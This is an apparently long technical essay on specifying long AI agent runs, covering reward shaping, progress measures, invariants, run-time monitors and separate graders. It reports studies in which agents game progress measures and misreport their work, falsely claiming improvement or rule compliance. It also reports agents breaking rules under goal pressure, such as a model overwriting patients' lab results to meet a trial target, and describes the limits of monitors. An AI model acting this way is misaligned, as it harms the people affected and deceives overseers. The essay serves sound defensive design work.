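The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait for it. Let γ = 1, so that a reward counts the same however long the agent waits, and let Φ be 0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 0 after delivery.

| Path | Total with fixed bonuses | Total with potentials |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B → C | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
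| C → A | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| One full lap | 2 | 0 |
| Straight to delivery | 12 | 10 |
| 100 laps, then delivery | 212 | 10 |

With fixed bonuses, each lap earns 2, so the agent does best by delaying delivery as long as it can. With potentials, an agent that throws the work away loses exactly the reward it earned by doing it, so each lap has a net reward of zero. That doesn't discourage laps, so a developer who wants the work finished soon still has to penalize time or set γ below 1.

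### Why the best policy stays the same

The result holds for any task, because the extra rewards cancel. Over three steps they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If G is the total reward of a run without shaping, the total with shaping after T steps is, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes it,

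G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which policy is best. If the run never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the run ends, the developer has to remove the term by setting Φ to zero in every final state.

Without that condition, the agent can earn more by stopping early. Suppose delivery is worth 1 instead of 10, and the agent may stop at C and keep its potential of 2. Stopping then earns 2 and delivering earns 1. If stopping leads to a final state with potential zero, it earns nothing, and delivery is again the better choice.

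Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that unless the developer knows something about the environment or its rewards, potentials are the only kind of step reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, apart from rescaling the original reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that individual steps in a circle can still earn positive rewards. Two of the three steps in the example do, so a log that records only milestones reached would show two advances on every lap. Progress reports should therefore include losses and compare the current state with the best earlier one.

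Rewarding each milestone only once also stops an agent from circling back to collect the same reward, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that this can still change which runs the agent prefers. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 3 for writing a design document will write one even when the job doesn't need it.

### Partial credit for unfinished runs

When the final potential is zero and the only real reward is for reaching the goal, every run that ends elsewhere gets the same total, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes. Unfinished work therefore earns no credit, as with a test of only the end result.

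Two recent training methods give up the guarantee for this reason. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) splits each run into segments, scores the work so far against a reference solution, and rewards each segment with the change in that score. Failed runs keep these rewards. *Tev* (2026) also keeps partial credit, but scales its measure to equal 1 exactly when a run passes the verifier, so any passing run outscores any failing one.

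That ordering holds for single runs but not for averages. Suppose one agent passes half the time and otherwise scores 0.2, for an average of 0.6, while another never passes but always scores 0.8. Training on the average would favour the agent that never passes. It is much safer to use partial credit to show a user how a run is going than to decide whether to accept the work.

### What the theorem leaves open

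The theorem holds for every bounded Φ, even one unrelated to the task, such as the number of files whose names begin with Q. It guarantees that the shaping reward will not change which policies are optimal under the final reward, so it can't be used to distinguish a good progress measure from a useless one. If the final reward is a poor proxy for the goal, the highest-scoring policy will still be one that exploits it.

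The theorem also does not apply when a harness stops as soon as the measure reaches its target, because the measure is then the objective and an agent can game it like any other proxy.

The ideal Φ(s) is the reward that the best possible agent could still expect from state s, and Klassen notes that using it would make learning easy. But anyone who could calculate it would already know how to do the task. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which is about agents that use websites, says that true potentials are rarely known and that practical methods give up the guarantee to get a useful signal. Whoever specifies a run therefore has to choose among imperfect measures, most often the number of failing tests, the error against a reference, the milestones reached or a judge's estimate.

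### Failing tests and error against a reference

The number of failing tests is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it treats all tests alike. One missing import can make 40 tests fail, yet adding it is not 40 times as much progress as fixing a subtle rounding error. *Tev* criticises the share of tests passed because it covers only what the final tests check and ignores regressions. If an agent fixes five tests and breaks five others, the total doesn't change. Recording which tests pass, as well as how many, solves this last problem. The next section covers re-testing earlier work.

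The error against a reference implementation is more informative, because it can show how far off each part is. In Anthropic's tutorial *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) asked for a cosmology solver that agreed with the reference implementation, CLASS, to within 0.1%. He chose that figure because CLASS and CAMB, the other standard solver, typically agree with each other to about that level. Pushing the error below it would mostly mean copying the quirks of CLASS.

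Claude's solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1%, but Mishra-Sharma doesn't consider it fit for production because it doesn't match CLASS acceptably in some regimes. The project also shows how an accurate measure can mislead. For a while, Claude tested its code at a single parameter point, meaning one set of values for the properties of the universe. The error there could fall steadily while the error elsewhere stayed large or grew. Mishra-Sharma's sample instruction for the loop asks for 0.1% "across the entire parameter range", so the specification was sound, but the tests covered only a tiny part of that range.

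A better measure would be the largest error over a few hundred points spread across the range, some of which change between sessions. Early progress would look worse, because one bad region would determine the figure, but a user could trust a drop in the figure.

### Milestones

Milestones suit work that has no numerical error to measure, such as moving a company's email to a new provider. Their usefulness depends on the rule for marking them reached. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each requirement one of three states: pending, verified or invalidated. The agent can claim that it has finished, but only a separate verifier can change the state, and it needs evidence to do so. In one task, the agent seemed to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no such file and left the milestone pending. After the agent extracted the image another way, the verifier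 found it on disk and marked the milestone verified.

The "invalidated" state serves the same purpose as the −2 in the table above. Without it, an agent that overwrites its own earlier work keeps the credit for that work.

Wu's team compared this verifier with one that saw only screenshots, on 354 runs by Qwen3.5-27B. It recognised 81% of the completed tasks, against 67% for the screenshot verifier. Its "done" verdicts were about as reliable as the screenshot verifier's, so the improvement was mainly that it wrongly marked fewer completed tasks as failed. The whole system raised the model's success rate on a benchmark of desktop tasks from 31.6% to 62.2%, though it also changed how the agent planned and recovered from errors. Faulty verification was still the most common type of failure among 83 failed runs that the team audited. In some of those runs, the verifier missed that later actions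 had undone earlier progress.

A milestone can also be empty, if its check would have passed anyway. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, have an agent write long command-line tasks in segments, each with its own checks, and set conditions that anyone writing milestones could borrow:

- The checks must fail on the state before the segment begins.
- They must also fail if the agent does everything except the segment's key step, the point where the usual method goes wrong in that environment.
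- They must ask the running software, for example by sending a query to the database, so that any correct method passes.
- The instructions must name every file, port or account that the checks rely on, without giving away the fix.

The team tested the first two conditions by replaying its reference solutions with parts removed. The checks failed in 601 of 602 cases when run before the segment, and in 598 of 604 when the key step was left out. Leaving out the key step also made the following segment fail in 84% of cases, so the milestones did build on one another.

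Small differences in pass rate on each segment become large ones over a run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed about 74%. At those rates, about 46% (0.88⁶) and 16% (0.74⁶) of runs would pass all six segments. The actual shares were 47% and 16%.

### A judge's estimate

When the work has no tests, reference or obvious milestones, users tend to ask a model whether the work is improving. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested how well this works. An agent had six cycles to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated sign-ups from the page's size, the number of steps, the length of the text and whether there was a clear button to click. After each cycle, one of three gates decided whether to keep the change.

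| Gate | Regressions accepted | Real improvements rejected | Best sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 100% | 0% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 40% | 37% | 100 | 87 |
| The simulator's count | 0% | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. (These figures are averages over three runs.) In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from the site's starting level of 33 to 104. It then added testimonials and similar touches, and sign-ups fell to 91 while it reported three more successes.

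The stronger judge made errors in both directions. It had learned the conventional wisdom about web design but had no information about how these particular visitors would respond. On a second task, where the judge could check the requirements by reading the page, it accepted no useless changes. Park and Choi conclude that a judge's access to the outcome matters more than its ability.

The experiment had only three runs per gate, and the researchers wrote the simulator themselves, including the penalty for heavy pages that made testimonials harmful. The simulator's gate accepts only changes that raise the simulator's count, so its zeros in the table follow from the design. The size of the gap therefore means little, but the difference between the two tasks is harder to dismiss, since the same judge failed on one and succeeded on the other.

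The simulator's count was itself a proxy. When the agent removed the email confirmation step for new users, the count rose, but the judge objected that the extra sign-ups would be unverified. A real business might well agree with the judge.

A judge's estimate can still help in training. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model's estimate as the potential Φ, so that its mistakes cancel over a run. They therefore don't change which policy is best, as they can when developers let a model write the step rewards freely.

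### Scoring every action

A measure could in principle judge each action instead of each session. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for puzzles that an ordinary program, the oracle, can solve. An action scores +1 if it is the oracle's choice or equally good, 0 if it is legal but worse, and −1 if it is illegal. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the oracle computes D(s), the fewest moves needed to finish from state s, and rewards every move that lowers D by one. D is a true loop variant, which is rare outside programs and puzzles.

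The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three games and compared the results with ordinary training that rewards only the final outcome.

| Game | Untrained | Outcome rewards | Action rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

These rewards are not differences in potential, and Yuan's team makes no general claim that they preserve the best policy. If training added them up over a run, a Sokoban player could keep earning reward by repeatedly stepping away from the solution for 0 and back for +1. The method avoids this by comparing each action only with the alternatives at the same step, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero.

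The gains depend on the oracle's reliability. When the team swapped the +1 and 0 labels on a random 20% of legal Sokoban moves, success fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, barely better than with outcome rewards. Swapping 40% gave 16.8%. The gap between 14.6% and 16.8% is probably noise, since each figure comes from one trained model.

Most work has no such oracle. The team instead used a stronger language model's choices to train Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks. On airline tasks it had not seen, success rose from 26.1% to 46.4%, compared with 34.8% for outcome rewards. In telecommunications, which it had not trained on, it solved slightly more tasks on average (22.5% against 20.2%) but fewer tasks three times out of three (4.4% against 7.0%). For a single long run, checking every action is therefore worthwhile only where something close to an oracle exists. Elsewhere it is better to check less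 often and more reliably.

### Refactoring

Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, often breaks things first, even when done well. Suppose five features of a shop each calculate the order total separately and 12 tests fail. Moving all five to one shared calculation may raise the number of failing tests to 40 before it brings them down to zero. A gate that keeps only sessions that reduce the number of failing tests would discard a valuable session that ended at 40. Mishra-Sharma's tutorial suggests a similar rule, telling the agent never to commit code that breaks passing tests. Park and Choi acknowledge that their own gate has this flaw and also rejects harmless maintenance that leaves the measure unchanged.

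Floyd's method can handle this, because a loop variant can be a pair of numbers compared in dictionary order. Let the pair be (separate calculations, failing tests). The pair falls if the first number falls, or if the first stays the same and the second falls. The refactoring takes it from (5, 12) to (1, 40), which is lower, and later sessions take it to (1, 0). The sequence must still end, since the first number can fall only a few times and the second can only fall in between. An agent could cheat by deleting features to lower the first number, but the tests for those features would then fail, and the second number would never reach zero.

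The pair doesn't protect the user if the agent runs out of time at (1, 40). The agent should do this work on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code, so that the earlier version stays intact, and it should have a deadline for getting back below 12 failing tests. For open-ended work, Park and Choi suggest a looser arrangement in which the harness requires measured gains only after the measure has been flat for a set time.

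### Negative results

A researcher who spends three days showing that an approach cannot work has made progress, even if the error has not fallen and no milestone has been reached. Mishra-Sharma's sample entry for an agent's progress file records that one method for solving the equations failed because the system was too stiff, and lists the replacement. Huang and colleagues have Épi store failed approaches, and the reasons they failed, in a memory that later sessions search.

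Giving credit for negative results is risky, because an agent can always think of another bad idea and refute it. One remedy is to have the agent list the plausible approaches before it starts and state what result would rule out each one. The number of approaches still open then works much like a loop variant. The agent may add approaches later, but only with a reason, and the harness should report additions separately so that a growing list doesn't look like a shrinking one. If the agent has ruled out, say, five approaches and the main measure hasn't moved, it should stop and ask the user whether the question needs changing.

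### Activity without advance

The field case that prompted Park and Choi's experiment shows what happens without such a limit. An agent ran a consumer website for about six weeks and 61 cycles, judging each cycle by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the situation. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments were flat or zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but its analysis of the stagnation also counted as new, so the loop continued. After the operators made acceptance depend on real outcomes, the agent switched from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. This was one deployment without a control group.

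Counts of commits, lines of code or steps taken have the same weakness. In Huang and colleagues' study of terminal tasks, a model took six to ten turns on 170 of the tasks when it was free to choose. When the harness allowed only one turn, a model could still pass 96 of those 170. How much an agent does depends partly on its habits, so a long log is poor evidence that a task is advancing or even that it is hard.

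A harness can respond when a progress measure stops improving, even if it doesn't know why. A cheaper version of Épi for writing algorithms ends an investigation when further sessions no longer improve the best verified score. On 30 tasks, it cost 64% as much as Codex with the same model and scored about 5% higher in total. Most of that advantage came from faster programs, and Codex found the better solution on 61 of the 119 comparable problems, against 18 for Épi. The systems differed in several ways and each task was run only once, so the comparison can't show how much was lost by stopping early. Such a rule will probably miss some late improvements, so the number of sessions to allow without progress should depend on how much a late improvement would be worth.

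## Conditions that must hold throughout the run

A progress measure can improve while the agent does damage that the measure doesn't cover. Suppose the checkout agent works directly on a live shop. It turns off the fraud check for an afternoon to get cleaner benchmark readings, then turns it back on before finishing. Latency has fallen and the final tests pass, but the shop accepted stolen cards while the check was off.

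An invariant is a condition that must be true at every checked point of the run, such as "the fraud check is on". A goal, such as latency below 120 milliseconds, is usually false at the start and only has to become true by the end. A final check is done once, on the finished work. An instruction is text that the agent reads and may or may not follow, so "never turn off the fraud check" is only an instruction until someone checks, at set points, that the fraud check is on.

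### Safety and liveness

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, working on proofs about multiprocess programs, distinguished two kinds of requirement. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule that all file names must be in lower case is also a safety property.

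Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, writes G for "at every point" and F for "at some point":

Safety: G(the fraud check is on)

Liveness: F(latency is below 120 ms)

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning α such that αβ violates P for every continuation β.
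- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies P.

"Never email the customer list to outsiders" is a safety property because once an agent has broken it, nothing the agent does later can undo that. By contrast, an agent trying to reduce latency has not failed if latency is still 300 milliseconds on the fourth day, because it may succeed on the fifth.

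Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "keep the old checkout running until the new one is ready" combines the safety property "never switch off the old checkout before the new one is ready" with the liveness property "the new one is eventually ready". Safety proofs use invariants, while liveness proofs use a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, like the loop variants in the previous section.

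A liveness property without a deadline is of little use in a specification, because nobody can tell from the log of an unfinished run that an agent has violated "eventually". Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. For example, if latency must be below 120 milliseconds by noon on Friday, the agent has either met or broken the requirement by then.

### Why a run needs both invariants and a final check

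An agent that does nothing satisfies every invariant that was true at the start, so researchers who measure violations have to separate compliance from inaction. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) classifies each decision as a compliant action, a violation or no action, and excludes the no-action decisions from its violation rates. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that one small model, gpt-oss-20b, often used none of its work tools, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to do the job.

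A final check has the opposite weakness, since it misses anything the agent broke and then restored. A simple model in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much it can miss. At each step, a compliant agent breaks a rule with probability δ, and an agent that has broken one returns to compliance with probability γ. In a long run, the probability that the agent is compliant at any given moment approaches γ / (γ + δ).

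Suppose δ is 0.1% and γ is 1%. The agent is then compliant at the end of about 91% of runs, so a final check finds a problem in only 9%. But the chance that it broke a rule at some point in 2,000 steps is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. The final check therefore misses roughly nine in ten of the runs that went wrong. To bring the 86% down to 5%, the chance of a violation per step would have to fall to about 1 in 39,000.

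The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, but agents probably break rules mostly at the few points where a rule blocks the goal. The average of two violations per run could also come from 20 violations in each of a tenth of the runs and none in the rest. The minimum-over-time verifier described earlier catches violations in either case.

### Inductive invariants

Checking 2,000 steps gives information about those 2,000 steps only. An inductive invariant gives a guarantee for runs of any length. A condition I is inductive if:

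1. I is true at the start.
2. Whenever I is true and the agent takes any allowed step, I is still true afterwards.

The condition I is then true after the first step, therefore after the second, and so on. An allowed step is any step the harness lets through, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model behaves.

A spending cap shows why the second condition is easy to miss. *EAIR* (2026) describes simulated customer-service agents with a quarterly cap of $40 on compensation, where an agent could approve any single payment of up to $20 by itself. The total starts at $0, below the cap, but the limit on single payments does not keep it there, because one permitted payment can raise the total from $30 to $50. Agents exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 episodes, and in 47 of those they did so through payments by several agents, each of which was permitted.

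The repair is to allow a payment p only if T + p ≤ 40, which makes T ≤ 40 inductive for one agent working alone. With several agents it can still fail. Two agents may both read T = 20, both conclude that $20 is left, and both pay it out. The harness can prevent this by making agents reserve money before they pay it and by handling reservations one at a time. If R is the money reserved but not yet paid, the new invariant is

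T + R ≤ 40

An agent may reserve an amount r only if T + R + r ≤ 40, where T is the total paid and R is the total reserved. Paying moves the amount from R to T, so the sum doesn't change. T ≤ 40 isn't inductive by itself, but it follows from T + R ≤ 40, which is. Users often need a stronger condition like this to support the one they care about.

Coding agents are harder to constrain because nobody can list in advance the edits that will keep a program working. The harness can instead control which changes reach the main copy of the code. If the main copy passes its tests at the start, and the harness accepts a change only if the changed version passes the same tests, then "the main copy passes its tests" is an inductive invariant, however often the agent's working copy breaks. This requires that the agent can't edit the tests and that the tests give the same result each time.

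### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A run-time monitor watches an agent's actions and stops the ones that would break a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes what such a monitor can and cannot do. Because the monitor sees only the steps so far, it must stop any run whose beginning is unacceptable, even if later steps would have put things right. Monitors of this kind can therefore enforce only safety properties.

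A monitor cannot check "every payment eventually gets a receipt" during a run, because an agent that has just paid may be about to send one. It also cannot check "the agent's bid reveals nothing about a rival's sealed offer", because that depends on what the agent would have bid if the offer had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this limit to the guardrails that developers put around AI agents.

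Schneider adds that a monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. For example, it cannot enforce a deadline, because it can stop the agent but cannot stop time from passing.

Developers can relax one of these limits. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that monitors gain power if they can hold back actions and release them later. A monitor could hold a payment until the receipt is ready and then let both go. The paper also considers an assistant that sends email and money under three rules:

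- It must not transfer more than a daily cap to any one recipient.
- It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.
- It must not email personal information to an address that isn't on the approved list.

A program with a trusted clock can check the cap and the revocation exactly. Only a fallible judge can recognise personal information, so enforcement of the rule about it is only as reliable as the judge.

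In Schneider's theory, a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one it replaces, so a monitor that forbids everything prevents every violation of a safety property. Judging monitors only by the violations they prevent is a common mistake, because it favours monitors that stop useful work.

### Blocking, checking at commits and auditing

A harness can check a condition before each action, at each commit (a saved version of the work) or after the run.

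| When | What it can prevent | Main cost | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The violation itself | False alarms stop good work | Payments, deletions, emails, permissions |
| At each commit | Further work on top of a fault | Computing time, and it misses faults restored between commits | Tests, speed, file fingerprints |
| After the run | Nothing in this run | Someone has to read long logs | Rules that need judgement |

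Running a six-minute test suite after each of 2,000 steps would take 200 hours, but running it at 60 commits would take six hours. False alarms also cause delays. A monitor that wrongly blocks 0.5% of actions will interrupt a 2,000-step run about ten times, and if the agent has to wait for a sleeping user each time, it will get very little done.

A rule language makes it easier to specify and review which actions to block. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. The system can also stop the action, substitute another one, or have the model reconsider.

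In one test, a simulated household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without hand-written rules, it carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a hazard category, and with the rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules, and the checks took only milliseconds.

Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, were less reliable. The paper reports a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, which would mean that nearly everything the rules blocked was dangerous but that they missed about three in ten dangerous cases. One of its tables instead gives 95.6% as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped. One rule banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. Models have improved a lot since o1, but a newer model could still write the wrong rule from a vague requirement.

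Bhat and colleagues' system, interwhen, uses a language model to turn each rule in a policy document into a small program. For example, one program checks that a refund goes to the original payment method. The programs run while the agent works and return "true", "false" or "not enough information yet". Only actions that change something have to wait for the result. If a program returns "false", the system discards the work after that point and tells the agent what went wrong. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

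The team tested interwhen on simulated telephone-company tasks with Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model.

| Checks in use | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the policy document | 42.1% |
| Also rules added after studying failed runs | 71.1% |
| Also a check that the agent has made every required tool call | 87.7% |

The document alone produced less than a fifth of the improvement. Some of its rules were incomplete, such as one that allowed agents to add "at most" 2 gigabytes of data where the tasks required exactly 2. The team learned this by debugging runs on the same benchmark, so a company with a new set of rules should expect to do similar work before it sees similar gains. The last row comes from a check that the right things happen, which a list of prohibitions would not include.

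Stronger models gained less on a separate set of travel-booking tasks, where GPT-5.4 went from 55.0% to 57.7%. On a general safety benchmark, interwhen's checks raised Qwen3-30B's safety score from 48.8% to 72.3% but used about 32% more tokens.

With the same checking programs and up to four attempts, the system solved 97.9% of maze problems when the programs checked its work along the way, and 88.8% when they checked only the final answer. On a set of programming tasks, the figures were 76.5% and 64.0%. According to the team's model, checks that sometimes miss a violation still help, but false alarms can push an agent that was doing well off course.

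### Four families of conditions worth checking

Whatever worked before a change should still work after it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 software tasks in which an agent extends its own code through 5 to 15 steps, each with a limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent upgrades a Lua interpreter from version 5.1 of the language to 5.5. At most steps, the tests cover earlier behaviour as well as the new features.

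The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the tasks without failing any step. Across all the models, the share of runs with no failed step so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last. Failures came in clusters, with agents passing 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. If the outcomes of Opus 5.5's steps had been independent of each other, it would have completed an eight-step task without a failure only about 1% of the time.

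The scores don't show how many failures were regressions, because a step fails whether the agent breaks an old feature or misses a new one. The 18 optimisation tasks, where agents had to make a library faster without changing its output, come closer to showing this. Agents kept the output correct in 94.3% of the steps, and most of the failed steps had correct output but were too slow. Agents apparently keep a condition quite well when it is exact and they can test it themselves.

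In one migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade.

Some things must not change during the run, including the tests, the reference data, files outside the task and the permissions on all of them. The harness can store a fingerprint of each protected file (a short code that changes if the file does) and check it at every commit. Making the files read-only is better, since a fingerprint check misses a file that the agent changed and then restored between commits. Agents usually need to write new tests, so only the original tests should be protected, and the agent's own should go in a separate folder.

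**Resource limits.** Money, computing time and calls to paid services each need a limit on the total used during the run, as the compensation example shows. The harness should track these totals, because an agent may lose count when its history is compacted.

**An honest progress record.** In a sample of failed steps from Multi-step SWE, agents reported 52% as complete without mentioning any problem. Steps that agents reported as complete with no shortcomings failed 57% of the time, not much below the 65% for all steps. Reports from Opus 5.5 were more informative, with failure rates of 26% for steps it reported this way and 43% for all its steps.

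Throughout the run, the record should mark an item "passing" only if a verifier has passed it on the current version of the work. As with StructAgent's milestones, only the verifier should be able to write "passing", and the harness should reset the entry to "unknown" whenever the code the item depends on changes.

### How agents treat rules that block the goal

In several benchmarks, an agent can reach its target only by breaking a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such scenarios. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as "data entry errors" and overwrote them with qualifying values.

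Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Most models broke rules about as often when the prompt only mentioned the target as when it ordered the agent to reach it. GPT-5.5 broke them in 25.0% of runs with the first wording and 17.5% with the second, but with 40 runs each, that difference could be chance.

Pressure from a target can make an agent more likely to break a rule than a direct request would. When Ling and colleagues asked eight models outright to exceed a legal limit on an investment, none did. Given only a return target, two of them exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their trades. The models are several generations old, but the contrast suggests that testing whether an agent refuses a bad instruction reveals little about how it pursues a good one. Agents may be especially likely to break rules about procedure. *Beyond Goodhart's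 Law* (2026) reports that, under high pressure, agents complied least in privacy and in software operations, where they skipped backups or exported a whole database when one query would have been enough.

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, published in November 2026, comes closest to a long unattended run. A user in a simulated company gives the agent a task and leaves. The task can't be finished without breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that has only one of its two required signatures. In some runs the harness added persistence by telling the agent to finish the task and sending it back to work up to six times if it stopped early, much as the Ralph loop does. The table shows the average violation rates of 12 open models.

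| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document that the task points to | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's own instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3% of the document violations with persistence, the agent had seen the rule in its tool results before it first used a work tool. Half of the violations that persistence added came before the harness had sent the agent back even once, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause them. In 60 of the 178 violations that a model examined, the agent claimed in its final report that it had followed the rules.

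Models differed widely. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The tests included no proprietary models and used only one harness. The user's version of the rule also named the items it covered, which may have made it easier to follow. Even so, copying important rules from company documents into the specification takes little effort and seems likely to help.

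Stopping was the only way to comply, but the harness kept prompting the agent to continue. A specification can remove this conflict by treating an honest partial result as a success. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) separates a task's acceptable outcomes, which include a justified refusal or a request for help, from the limits on how the agent works. A harness that restarts the agent whenever it stops should make an exception when the agent names the rule that prevents it from continuing. Because 8.5% of runs still broke a rule that the user had stated directly, the harness should also block serious violations.

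### Work that has to break a condition for a while

Some good work requires breaking a condition temporarily. For example, an agent that renames a database column must also update the code that reads it, and the program fails until the agent has made both changes. If the harness required all tests to pass after every action, the agent could never start the rename.

Databases have long handled temporary violations with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together. The data must be consistent before and after a transaction but can be inconsistent during it, and other users never see the intermediate state. An agent can similarly work on a separate branch, with the harness checking the tests only at declared points, such as when the agent asks to merge into the main copy. The refactoring in the previous section, which temporarily broke more tests, would pass at those points.

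Declared points are unsuitable for conditions that nobody can restore. Sending customer data to an outsider halfway through a migration does the same harm as sending it at the end. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) therefore distinguishes hard invariants from soft ones, which the agent may break if it repairs them within a limited window. A soft invariant for the migration might be:

G(tests fail → F≤3 tests pass)

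Whenever the tests fail, they must pass again within three commits. This limit makes the rule a safety property, so the harness can detect exactly when the agent has broken it. Without the limit, an agent could postpone repairs forever. The harness should also set a maximum time between declared points, since an agent that never asks to merge would otherwise never be checked.

Faults are harder to find when the tests go a long time without passing. If every saved version should pass, the harness can find the one that introduced a fault by testing the middle version, then the middle of the half that contains the fault, and so on. With 200 versions, it has to test about eight. This search doesn't work if the tests are expected to fail partway through a migration, so it is better to split a large migration into several small ones that each end with passing tests.

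Sometimes an old condition should be permanently dropped. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changed the results of some calculations, so a correct upgrade has to fail some of the tests for version 5.2. Multi-step SWE requires the new result only where Lua's documentation changed it, and everything else must stay the same. In an ordinary project, the user can list the behaviour that should change before the run starts. If the agent thinks another test is out of date, it should report the test and leave it in place, because an agent that can remove tests can hide any regression by removing the tests that detect it.

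## Who writes the checks, who runs them, and how they are tested

The most obvious way for an agent to weaken the check on its own work is to delete a test. It can also judge the result too leniently, write tests that repeat its own misunderstanding, or read the tests and tailor its code to them. Each problem has a different remedy, and every remedy has a drawback.

| The worker does not | Failure this prevents | Cost |
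|---|---|---|
| Grade its own work | The agent approves mediocre or unfinished work | A second agent's time and fees |
| Write or edit the checks | The tests repeat the agent's mistake, or the agent weakens them | Someone else has to write them, and may demand things the user never asked for |
| See all of the checks | The agent fits its work to the tests | The agent has to guess, and good work fails if a hidden test demands something unstated |

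A harness can have one of these separations without the others. In the data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues, the agents could not write or read the tests, and a program did the grading. Yet seeing only the verdicts was apparently enough to lead most of the agents that could run the tests away from building a proper library.

### A separate grader

The planning agent and evaluator mentioned earlier come from a harness that Anthropic described in March 2026. The engineer who built it had found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

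The harness has three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator builds the product in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicks through the running application in a browser and scores it against a list of criteria, each with a minimum score. If any score is below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator receives the evaluator's notes.

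Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator asks for changes until both agree on a contract. The 27 criteria mentioned earlier came from one such contract. The generator therefore helps write the checks for its own work and sees all of them, and only the grading is left to the evaluator.

Working alone, Claude Opus 4.5 built a game maker whose characters did not respond to the keyboard. With the harness, the games were playable, although one level had a wall that the player could not jump over. The harness cost over 20 times as much. The planner also expanded the request to 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

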